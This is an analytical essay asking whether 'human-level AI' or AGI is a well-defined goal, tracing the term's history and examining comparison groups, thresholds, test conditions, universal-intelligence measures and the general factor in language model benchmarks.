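# Human-Level AI as a Goal: Whether It Is Well Defined and What Would Count as Achieving It

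## Where the goal came from and what a definition of it must settle

Human-level artificial intelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that matches people in ability. Researchers have pursued it since the 1950s. The leading AI companies now say it is their goal, mostly under the name artificial general intelligence (AGI), which emphasizes breadth of ability. There is no general agreement on what would count as reaching it. When OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was close, Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, pointed out that machines had met some of the older definitions years before and still fell short of others. Part of the reason for the disagreement is that the founders of the field stated the goal as an ambition, and the definitions came decades later.

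### The founders' aim

Historians usually date the field of AI from a workshop at Dartmouth College, New Hampshire, in the summer of 1956. John McCarthy, who taught mathematics at Dartmouth, Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories had proposed it the year before. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans" and improve themselves. They thought ten men working for two months could make a significant advance on one or more of these goals.

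The goal was broad from the start ("every aspect", "any other feature"). Although Alan Turing had described his imitation game in 1950, the Dartmouth proposal contains no test for deciding when a machine has simulated a feature of intelligence well enough, and it does not specify whose intelligence the machine should resemble. The proposers expected writing the programs to be the hard part.

Forecasts soon followed. The most quoted is by Herbert Simon, another pioneer of the field, who wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The line is often dated to Simon (1965), *The shape of automation for men and management*, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early AI forecasts to their sources for the funder Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. Muehlhauser also thinks the forecast is less extreme than it looks, because Simon went on to predict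 that people would keep the jobs in which they had the greatest comparative advantage, such as work in rough physical surroundings and face-to-face services.

That reading probably concedes too much. Comparative advantage is about who is *relatively* better at a job, so it may make no economic sense to give a machine work that it can do. Simon made two easily confused forecasts in one passage, one about ability and one about employment, and only the first is about human-level AI.

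Others made equally bold predictions. Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that by the end of the century someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The usual term now is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly all domains. Ordinary researchers were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, which Muehlhauser also reports, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that.

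Some of the early confidence rested on chess. Several of the first researchers believed that a few principles explained all intelligent behaviour, and that anyone who found them in chess could apply them everywhere else.

### The turn to narrow problems

The AI programs of the 1960s fell short of expectations, handling little beyond carefully simplified problems, and funders cut their support. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text or was likely to soon, and the US government then cancelled its funding for translation projects. In 1973 the Lighthill report led the British government to end its support for AI research in all but two universities. DARPA, the US military's research agency, reduced its AI funding at about the same time.

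Funding returned within a few years of the cuts, but for narrower work than the original aim. Engineers had begun to build expert systems, programs that capture how a specialist makes decisions in one line of work. These narrow systems were feasible and profitable. One of them, R1, configured customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Nilsson, a leading researcher of that period whom Muehlhauser quotes, dates the change of focus to the 1970s and says it happened because building general systems was "very hard".

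Older researchers, embarrassed by the forecasts made in the 1960s, warned younger ones against making more. A later search for individuals' published predictions of human-level AI found only three from 1971 to 1992.

Adams, Arel and colleagues wrote in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012) that the field had "largely settled for" narrow AI, meaning systems that are competent in one task or a small family of tasks. Their classic example is IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov but would have needed much reprogramming to apply its skill to another kind of problem. Their other example is IBM's Watson, which defeated two all-time champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 but wrongly answered a question about Chicago's airports that any frequent flier could have answered. Moving Watson's technology to insurance or call-centre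 work would also have taken extensive reprogramming, which they compare to performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task.

Narrow does not mean weak, then. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and as narrow as a machine can be.

### A new name for an old aim

Some of the founders thought their colleagues had given up too much. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, a paper from the late 1990s, McCarthy complained that slow progress and the demand for usable results had led many to "mistakenly redefine AI", leaving to people some of the work a human-level program would have to do itself, mainly deciding which facts matter.

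McCarthy's example is an exam question that asks how to find the height of a building with a barometer. The examiner wants the student to compare the air pressure at the top and the bottom. But a student could also drop the barometer from the roof and time the fall, compare the lengths of the building's and the barometer's shadows, or offer the barometer to the janitor in return for being told the height. Marking these answers takes knowledge of roofs, shadows and janitors that nobody could have listed beforehand. Most AI programs don't have to handle such open-ended problems, because a person has already decided what the program should take into account. McCarthy called this a "bounded informatic situation" and held that no system confined to it could reach the human level.

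Minsky, Singh and Sloman made a similar criticism in *The St Thomas Common Sense Symposium* in 2004. They wrote that most researchers had "retreated from that ambitious aim" of building a machine with common sense, and had instead each developed a technique that did well on one class of problem and poorly on almost everything else. In 2005, Nilsson proposed tying the goal to the jobs people do for pay.

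Ben Goertzel, a mathematician by training who ran small AI companies, set out to build a community. Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that a main purpose was to make it easier to attract money and volunteers for Goertzel's own projects. At a first workshop, in Bethesda in 2006, many researchers turned out to share the old ambition but had kept quiet about it because they feared for their reputations. A yearly conference followed from 2008. Goertzel insisted that it favour no particular method, since earlier discussions had tied the goal to one approach or another, as McCarthy's had to logic. This let people with very different programs talk to each other, but when Adams and colleagues, including Goertzel, met in 2009 to draw up a roadmap, they found that they had no "commonly agreed upon target result".

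The goal got its new name around 2002, when Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects under the working title "Real AI". According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, that title was too provocative, so Goertzel asked friends for a better one, and Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". "Strong AI" was already in use, but its opposite, "weak AI", is an odd description of a champion chess program, and philosophers used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. The new term was also appealing because it recalled the general factor, or *g*, the single statistical factor psychologists use to summarise the positive correlations among people's scores on different mental tests.

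Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the term "artificial general intelligence" before Legg did, though neither Legg nor Goertzel knew this at the time. It appeared in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 conference paper about future arms races. Gubrud meant AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason from it, and can replace a human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". His examples range from managing a mine to planning a battle. He added that such systems need not be conscious or have any other quality that their work does not require.

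Goertzel and Pennachin's book defines AGI as systems that have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", can solve "a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts", and can learn to deal with "new problems" that were unknown to them when their makers built them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, quotes this definition beside Gubrud's. It omits the words "industrial or military" from Gubrud's definition, which makes that definition read as broader than it was.

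The same phrase has covered both definitions since the beginning. Gubrud's compares a system with the human brain and the work it does, while Goertzel and Pennachin's describes a kind of mind without comparing it with ours. A system that ran mines, factories and air forces as well as any human staff, but had no understanding of itself, would meet Gubrud's definition and fail Goertzel and Pennachin's. A machine that had some grasp of its own workings and slowly taught itself one unfamiliar puzzle after another, but never got as good as a twelve-year-old at any of them, might meet Goertzel and Pennachin's definition but would certainly fail Gubrud's.

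Legg then brought the term into industry as a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. *Artificial General Intelligence or AGI* (2024), a short history of the term, repeats his recollection that around 2007 anyone who talked about general AI was considered "at best eccentric". OpenAI later wrote its own definition of AGI into its charter, and Bengio's *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* cites human-level capability across a broad range of abilities as the declared goal of the leading companies. According to Musser, the term has since steered trillions of dollars of investment. Goertzel had wanted a name that would help raise money, and it did, though mostly for other people.

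The technology that made the goal look attainable also came from outside Goertzel's circle. It was the large language model, a neural network (a program that adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers as it trains) whose basic training is predicting text. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, argues that this task is special, despite sounding narrow, because predicting text well requires learning a great deal about the world, and a user can then ask the model for almost anything. On this view, the first large language models were already general, though barely articulate.

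Researchers compare such models with one another, and with people, on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The models almost always run inside a harness, the software that supplies memory, tools and instructions and lets the model act. A better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model. Burnell and colleagues liken crediting the model with that gain to concluding that a person has become more intelligent after being given a calculator.

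### Four things to fix

To decide whether a machine has reached the human level, we must first specify four things: what to measure, which people to compare the machine with (the comparison group), how well it must do (the threshold), and under what conditions it takes the test. The example of a household's yearly tax return shows how much the answer depends on each.

A definition of human-level AI must first settle what to measure. To test whether a system is "good at taxes", an examiner could mark a finished return, set questions on tax law, or give the system a rule that parliament passed last week and see how fast it learns to apply it. Each is a reasonable test, but they may rank different systems first, since some systems would answer the questions very well and still get the return wrong.

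Suppose the examiner marks finished returns and, to use invented figures, the system gets 85 out of 100 right, ordinary adults working alone get 70, and accountants get 97. Whether the system is above or below the human level then depends on which humans are meant. There is no single score for humans in general, and many people have never filled in a tax return.

Even with ordinary adults as the comparison group, a definition must still set the threshold. Matching them could mean beating their average, doing better than 99 in every 100 of them, or doing as well as they do for every kind of household. A system that handles nearly all employees correctly and nearly all farmers wrongly can beat the adults' average and still fall short of human level for farmers.

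The test conditions may matter most, and they are the easiest to overlook. One condition is whether the system gets a shoebox of crumpled receipts or a typed list of totals. If somebody has sorted the receipts and thrown out the ones that do not count, McCarthy's complaint applies, since a person has done the part that needed judgment. Other conditions are whether the system may search the web, use tax software, try five times or telephone the taxpayer, and whether the people in the comparison group may do the same. Burnell and colleagues want both sides to have identical instructions and tools. They also want to test an AI system as a whole, including any built-in tools, while psychologists usually take people's tools away before a test. It is not obvious how to satisfy both wishes at once.

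Neither of the early definitions settles much on this list. Gubrud named something to measure, usefulness in operations, but did not specify whose brain the system should be compared with. Goertzel and Pennachin have no comparison group, and "reasonable" and "variety" are too vague to serve as thresholds. Burnell and colleagues are far more exact. They would measure ten mental faculties against a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, under matched conditions. But they do not set a threshold for AGI. They describe a system that beats the sample's median on all ten faculties and another that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten, and do not say which of the two would qualify.

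## "Human level": which people, which tasks and on what scale

People differ so much in ability that both of the systems Burnell and colleagues describe could count as human-level. In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the online essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre treats these differences as the first core problem with the phrase "human-level".

### Four comparison groups

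Most writers compare AI with one of four groups. The least demanding standard is a typical adult. Burnell and colleagues chose educated adults because they want to know how a system will do in real situations, which require knowledge that people mostly acquire through schooling. I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine had to outdo even the cleverest people, which makes the best expert in each field the standard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom went further in *Superintelligence* (2014), imagining a system that reaches a "human baseline" and later equals all of humanity combined (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, 2026).

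Some invented scores out of 100 give an idea of how far apart these targets are.

| Task | The system | Typical adult | Educated adult | Best expert in the field | All of humanity together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in a company's accounts | 97 | 30 | 50 | 94 | 99 |
| Explaining a contract in plain words | 85 | 45 | 70 | 96 | 97 |
| Planning a family's house move | 65 | 60 | 72 | 93 | 95 |
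| Tasks on which the system at least equals the group | | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

If reaching a group's level means doing at least as well as the group on every task, the system has reached the level of a typical adult but of no other group. It falls short of the educated adult only on the house move. It would beat the educated adult by 18 points on a plain average of the three tasks, and would count as superhuman if judged on the accounts alone.

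The scores in the best-expert column come from different people. The accountant who scores 94 probably plans a house move about as well as most people. A system could therefore be more broadly able than anyone who has ever lived and still fail to match the best expert in each field. The last column is even stranger because it compares one copy of a program with eight billion people who can divide up the work, although programs can be copied too.

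Burnell and colleagues consider requiring a system to match the highest score in their whole sample, and point out that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. The highest score also depends on how many people the researchers test. The best of 100,000 people will usually beat the best of 100, so the bar would rise with the size of the study.

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) goes further and calls the comparison with "human" ill-defined. People vary with culture, upbringing, education and access to tools, and there is no standard list of tasks or agreed way of combining abilities into one measure. On this view, "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a definition. That seems right about the phrase on its own, but anyone using it can specify the people, the tasks and the way of combining abilities, as Burnell and colleagues did for the people.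 These choices would still be somewhat arbitrary, but that is a smaller problem than leaving the term undefined.

The choice of tasks needs the same care. In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI experts, asked them when unaided machines would do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The question excluded tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service. But the group's *Human-Level AI* (2014) warns against taking "every" too literally. If a few customers still preferred human waiters, a machine would fall short of a standard that covered all economically useful skills, though this would change almost nothing in practice.

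### Whether minds fall on one scale

The word "level" suggests a scale on which every mind has a place. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, denied that such a scale exists in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). If intelligence had a single dimension, Kelly argues, we should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, but zoologists have no evidence for any such ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

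The argument has an exact form, which D’Ambrosio and Hedden give in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, a paper about words like "healthy" and "intelligent" that depend on several things at once. Let V<sub>i</sub>(x) be how well mind x does at ability i. Under what they call the Strong Pareto Rule,

x is at least as intelligent as y if and only if V<sub>i</sub>(x) ≥ V<sub>i</sub>(y) for every ability i.

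If two minds are each better than the other at something, neither ranks above the other, and they are not equal either. Ranking them requires a further assumption about how much of one ability makes up for a lack of another.

The rule is so strict that, because of the acorns, it ranks no human being above a squirrel. It also leaves most pairs of people unranked, which matters for interpreting test results. Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median on all ten of their faculties as matching at least half of their sample, which is true for each faculty taken alone. If the faculties were independent, a system just above the median on all ten would match or beat only about one person in a thousand on every faculty (one half to the tenth power). People's abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share is larger, but it would reach half only if the same people were in the bottom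 half on every faculty.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden find so much incompleteness implausible, and the table suggests why. The system leads the educated adult by 47 points on the accounts and 15 on the contract, and trails by 7 on the house move. If the scores can be added and the first two tasks count equally, the educated adult comes out ahead only if the move counts at least about nine times as much as either of them. For the system to beat the best expert, the accounts would have to count more than 13 times as much as each of the other tasks. Although the weights are arbitrary, hardly any sensible choice of them would change which side comes out ahead in pairs like these.

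### Why the first human-level system would be superhuman

Under the strict standard, a system is human-level only when it is at least as good as people at every ability. It therefore reaches human level when its weakest ability does. Its other abilities got there earlier and, unless they have since declined, are now further ahead. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, illustrated this with arithmetic, which a system built at that time with the full set of human skills would have done far better than people.

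The size of the overshoot depends on how much time passes between a system's first ability reaching the human level and its last. If a system matched people at checking accounts ten years before it matched them at planning house moves, and its speed at accounts doubled every two years, it would check accounts 32 times as fast as a person by the time it became "human-level". There would be no overshoot if all its abilities reached the human level together, but that is unlikely when some abilities are far above people's and others far below.

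Grace thinks the term is misleading because it brings to mind a machine that competes with people as an equal. AI Impacts cautions that the effects people predict from human-level AI may occur before any system strictly qualifies. For example, a system that is superhuman at programming, persuasion and chemistry but very bad at folding laundry would fail the strict standard, but that would not make it safe.

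A looser standard would let a machine's strengths make up for its weaknesses and count it as human-level once it is as valuable as a person. AI Impacts rejects this standard because a company may already pay more for a microscope than for an employee, and a microscope has none of the traits that make people interested in human-level AI.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, think the problem starts with the list of abilities, before any weights are assigned. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Since there are enormously many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to sort them into types, the list of abilities is a matter of choice. Someone could still choose a list, weight it and give a system a general intelligence score of 3.56, but somebody else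 could build an equally plausible model and get a very different number.

They propose replacing the scale from narrow AI through human level to superintelligence with a contrast between "familiar" and "strange" intelligence. A mind is familiar to the degree that it resembles ours, either in what it does or in how it does it, so a dog's is more familiar than an octopus's. They expect AI to be the strangest intelligence people have met, because its architecture, environment and goals have so little in common with ours. They also expect it to combine superhuman results with mistakes that few people would make, sometimes within a single domain. This view comes partly from the philosopher Susan Schneider, who argues that today's chatbots would have to be "dumbed down" in some respects to pass for a normal human. She concludes that we could be unprepared for superintelligence if we wait for a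 humanlike machine as the sign that it is near.

People who do well at the puzzles in IQ tests may tend to do well at other things, but that is a correlation found in one species, and a machine's high score on the same puzzles doesn't justify assuming that it will do well at other things too. A ridiculous failure proves equally little, since humans fall for optical illusions and are still considered generally intelligent. Researchers can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by altering it in ways that no person would notice, and critics have taken this to show that the classifier understood nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in which classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see.

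Their case against a precise scale is convincing. Their forecast that people will probably stay ahead of machines at some things is a separate matter, because having many dimensions does not stop one mind from being ahead on all those that people care about. They also accept that a chess program is narrower than a person "by almost any plausible metric". If every plausible metric gives the same answer, a comparison can be sound without a scale behind it. (Whether any intelligence, including ours, is general is a further question.)

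### Vague or incoherent

A word can be meaningful without having a sharp boundary, although critics of "human level" sometimes argue that it means nothing because it lacks one. A vague word has clear cases, clear non-cases and disputed cases in between, while an incoherent word has no consistent use. D'Ambrosio and Hedden distinguish the two by counting how many ways of combining abilities into an overall ranking are compatible with the word's meaning. If there are none, the word is incoherent in its overall sense. If there is exactly one, its comparisons are sharp, and if there are several, they are vague.

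There is a serious possibility that the idea of an overall level of ability is incoherent. D'Ambrosio and Hedden apply to abilities a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 about combining voters' preferences. Suppose that scores on an ability show only which mind is better, and that we cannot compare a gap in one ability with a gap in another. Then no method can rank three or more minds completely and consistently for every possible set of scores while also meeting three modest conditions: a mind that is better at everything ranks higher, the order of two minds depends only on their own scores, and no single ability always determines the ranking.

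They doubt that most such words are in this position, since people use them successfully all the time. They find it most natural to allow that gaps in different abilities are comparable to some extent, so a large lead in one can outweigh a small deficit in another. Nothing fixes the exact weights, so the word is vague. Another option they mention is to ignore improbable combinations, such as a person with extremely high verbal intelligence and extremely poor spatial reasoning. That might work for people, but it doesn't help with AI systems, which normally have lopsided profiles.

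*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), a paper dated 1 April, parodies the argument that a term is meaningless if it covers many dimensions. It "proves" that no machine can ever be larger than a human. "Human-level largeness", it argues, might refer to height, weight, volume or the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height, so any machine will be larger on some measures and smaller on others, and talk of larger machines is meaningless. Yet a container ship is larger than a person. The parody works against Kelly's argument as Kelly states it, but it does not establish that intelligence resembles size. The ship is an easy case because height, weight and volume have agreed units and mostly rise together.

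Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares the pursuit of AGI with driving towards a region with no sharp border. A short post from January 2025, *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near*, uses the example of a holiday in New York. Travellers who start far away agree easily on the direction, but as they get closer they argue about whether they meant the state or the city, Brooklyn or Broadway, and which theatre. The post concludes that so much argument about whether AGI has arrived is a sign that it is very close.

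One reader objected that people also disagree heavily about what the second coming of Christ will look like, which is no reason to expect it soon. Another put the inference into a formula. If P is the probability that AGI has arrived, judged before taking the dispute into account, then

probability of AGI given the dispute = 1 / (1 + V × (1 − P)/P),

where V is the probability of such a dispute without AGI divided by its probability with AGI. Take P to be 10%. If a dispute would be ten times less likely without AGI (V = 0.1), the answer is 53%, but if it would be nearly as likely (V = 0.8), the answer is only 12%. So everything depends on V, and V may well be high, because companies have raised a great deal of money on the promise of AGI and have reasons to announce it early. Disagreement about the definition is also poor evidence, since Gubrud's definition already conflicted with Goertzel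 and Pennachin's when no machine was near either. Only the disagreement about arrival is new.

Still, the comparison with a journey rebuts the claim that the concept was always empty. People can set out for a region that has no exact border, get nearer to it and know when they are far away. Similarly, a pocket calculator is clearly not human-level, and a system that beat the best expert at every task would clearly be at least human-level.

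Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, makes the best case on the other side. She accepts that many useful concepts, such as justice and love, are fuzzy, and that AGI used to be one of them. If AI had improved smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, the various definitions of AGI might all have come true at about the same time. But progress has been uneven, so AI can meet some definitions well before others. Toner imagines three people who think they agree about AGI. One means o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, with tools. Another means AI that could run civilisation without us, and the third means a machine that works exactly like a human brain, including its consciousness.

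"Human-level AI" is ambiguous as well as vague, because people use it for different goals. A machine could run civilisation, for example, without working anything like a brain. Writers can remove this ambiguity by saying which goal they mean. *Turing cycles*, a philosopher's blog post from 2026, calls human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities" and says that AI has it in one sense but not in another. Even after someone specifies the people, the tasks and the threshold, some borderline cases will remain, but no more than people accept with words like "adult" or "healthy".

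### Fair conditions

The result of a comparison also depends on what each side may use. After the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote that the ability of current AI varies by several orders of magnitude with the resources and help a system gets and with how people report its results. He therefore cautioned against treating a task as simply within or beyond that ability. Majumdar would accordingly attach a budget to every claim about AGI, limiting computing, memory, practice, time and tool use.

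Human contestants at the Olympiad get three problems and four and a half hours on each of two days. They work with pen and paper and may not talk to anyone except to ask the invigilators about the wording. AI systems often produce many solutions to a problem and submit the one they rate best. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* likens this to several students working separately and handing in their best answer. A student who solves a certain kind of problem 30% of the time would solve it 94% of the time with eight independent tries and a reliable way of picking a correct answer. The Olympiad's president said the organisers could not validate the methods behind the AI results, including the amount of computing used.

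A comparison can also be unfair to the people in it, who do worse than they could if they are bored, badly paid or short of time. In a test of dangerous abilities, an unfairly low human score makes the machine look more dangerous than it is. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, therefore asks developers to state at least how long the human participants had and what resources they could use.

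Human scores are harder to interpret when the people tested can use AI tools. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the evaluation group METR took some of its human scores from people who had eight hours per task and access to AI tools, and noted that this may have raised the scores. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build and improve AI agents, had two people attempt each task within a flexible four-hour limit, with help from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agent they were compared with used the same model and did worse than the better of the two people on most tasks, though neither side was consistently ahead.

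Comparing a model with a person who can use it is useful for measuring what the person adds, but it gives little evidence of whether the model has reached the human level. The person can always submit the model's answer unchanged, so the model does better only if the person makes that answer worse. The human standard also rises each time the model improves, because the person can use the improved model. Garfinkel and colleagues make a similar point with a joke proof that no machine could ever be larger than the same machine and a human together.

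Giving a person and a machine the same rules does not make the test conditions equal. If both get a thousand-page manual and one hour, only the machine can read all of it. Without the manual, the test compares the person's memory with what the machine stored in training. There is also no neutral way to equate a person's time with a computer's. An equal time limit favors a machine that can run many attempts at once, while an equal budget may favor the person if the machine is expensive to run.

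The sensible conditions for calling AI "human-level" depend on why somebody is asking. Grace distinguishes AI that does what people do at any cost from AI that does it for what a human worker costs, and thinks the first could come years earlier. In AI Impacts' example, a system that reproduces one human's abilities for ten billion dollars a year would replace no workers. It would still matter to anyone worried about what it might do to get resources for itself, or about how governments would react to learning that it existed.

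## "General": whether any intelligence, including ours, is general

The word "general" distinguishes AGI from narrow AI, but researchers use it in at least three senses. They may mean that a system succeeds in every environment a computer could simulate, that systems that are better at one task tend to be better at others, or that one system can handle a wide range of specified tasks. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, denies that people are general, while Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, says they are. Much of their disagreement comes from using the word in different senses.

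### Success in every computable environment

The broadest definition of intelligence comes from Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Their paper *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines it as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turns this into a formula. An agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions. An environment is anything that returns a new observation and a numerical reward after each action, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Chess, for example, is an environment that gives a reward for winning.

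The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ).

Here μ is an environment, and Σ adds up the terms for every environment that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward, limited to between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>, so simple environments count for far more than complicated ones.

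The environments must be weighted because infinitely many of them cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Their example is a test question about which number follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although the formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58. An intelligent agent should choose the simple pattern, and the weights make such choices succeed on average.

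Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were only two environments, a guessing game with a complexity of 3 bits and chess with a complexity of 10 bits. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. A chess program that earns a reward of 1 at chess and 0 at the guessing game scores about 0.001 overall. A learner that earns 0.6 at the guessing game and 0.1 at chess scores about 0.075, roughly 77 times as much.

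Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have worked. They are less sure about people. Because much of the brain is devoted to processing information from our particular senses, they suggest that a human might not score high compared with some machine-learning programs.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because it depends on the shortest program for each environment. To be certain we had found that program, we would have to know what every shorter program eventually produces. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can distinguish them from programs that are merely slow. Legg and Hutter accept this, since they were offering a definition and expected practical tests to come later. Legg and Veness tried to build such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

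A more serious problem is that K depends on the language the programs are written in (technically, the choice of "reference machine"). If the language has the rules of chess built in, a description of chess is very short. Suppose chess now takes 2 bits and the guessing game takes 10. The chess program's score rises to 0.25 and the learner's falls to about 0.026, so the ranking reverses.

Legg and Hutter knew this could happen. Changing the language changes complexities by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. But eight bits are enough to change a weight by a factor of 256. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, as long as the languages were simple.

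Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of language. AIXI is an idealised agent that by construction gets the highest possible score in its own language. They built another language that gives almost all the weight to one environment, which gives no reward forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and the maximum reward forever if it is any other. In that language AIXI scores close to 0, and agents that start with a different action score close to 1. In a third language, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, because the most heavily weighted environment penalises any other behaviour. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

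These languages are contrived, as they admit, and the measure would be stronger with a natural one, but so far nobody has identified one. Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily different machines can simulate each other, but the calculation turned out to have no solution. Requiring a language to be easy to translate into some standard language doesn't help, because someone must still choose the standard. We also can't avoid weights by looking for an agent that does at least as well as a rival everywhere and better somewhere. Leike and Hutter proved that no such agent exists, because for any behaviour there is a computable environment that rewards exactly that behaviour and punishes the alternatives.

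This kind of generality may also not be worth having. Legg and Hutter's formula measures how well an agent copes when it might be in any universe, but people have only ever had to cope with one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents that start with a good deal of knowledge about the Earth do better here than the universal agent, and that nobody would want to ride in a car the universal agent was driving. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight those environments.

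### Abilities that rise and fall together

For psychologists, "general intelligence" is the general factor, *g*, which Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 to explain why people's scores on different mental tests are correlated. A common way to estimate *g* is to give several tests to many people and find the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variance, the usual measure of how much people's scores differ. This sum, called the first principal component, typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in human data.

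A strong general factor describes how test scores correlate across a population, and it can appear even if every member is narrow. Suppose we test a hundred pocket calculators, a few of which have dead batteries, on addition, multiplication and square roots. The working ones get everything right and the dead ones get nothing right. A single factor then explains 100% of the variance, yet none of the calculators can do anything but arithmetic. Researchers have also found evidence of a general factor in mice. Nor does the factor need to correspond to any single thing in the brain, because scores would correlate even if each test drew on many small abilities and shared only some of them with other tests.

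*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies the method to language models, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. It covers 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, and 14 benchmarks. More than half of the possible scores are missing, mostly because old models were never tested on the new benchmarks and developers stopped reporting the old ones. The main results therefore come from smaller subsets of the data, with four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming. Some analyses add a fifth, on graduate-level science.

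| Models | Benchmarks | Number of models | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with complete scores | 5 | 19 | 90% |
| The same, with the trend over time removed | 5 | 19 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 4 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 4 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

The 90% looks far stronger than anything in human data, but this is partly because later models beat earlier ones at nearly everything, which makes all the scores rise together. When Krakauer removed this trend over time, 77% remained.

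The fall that Krakauer's title refers to was from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, on five benchmarks with seven models in each period. Krakauer attributes it to developers who had all been following one recipe and then began to specialise, for example in writing code. The evidence for a real change is thin, and the fall may have occurred because models were approaching full marks on the benchmarks. When they do, the differences that remain are mostly noise, and correlations shrink even if the underlying abilities are as closely linked as before.

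The share drops further, to 64%, on four benchmarks after the arrival of models that specialise in long chains of reasoning. That figure is weak evidence because it comes from only four models. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of seven models, so that any correlation was due to chance, the first component of four benchmarks still reached about 64% in one trial out of 20. With only four models, chance would produce a share that large much more often. Krakauer accepts that no test can confirm a second factor in such a small group.

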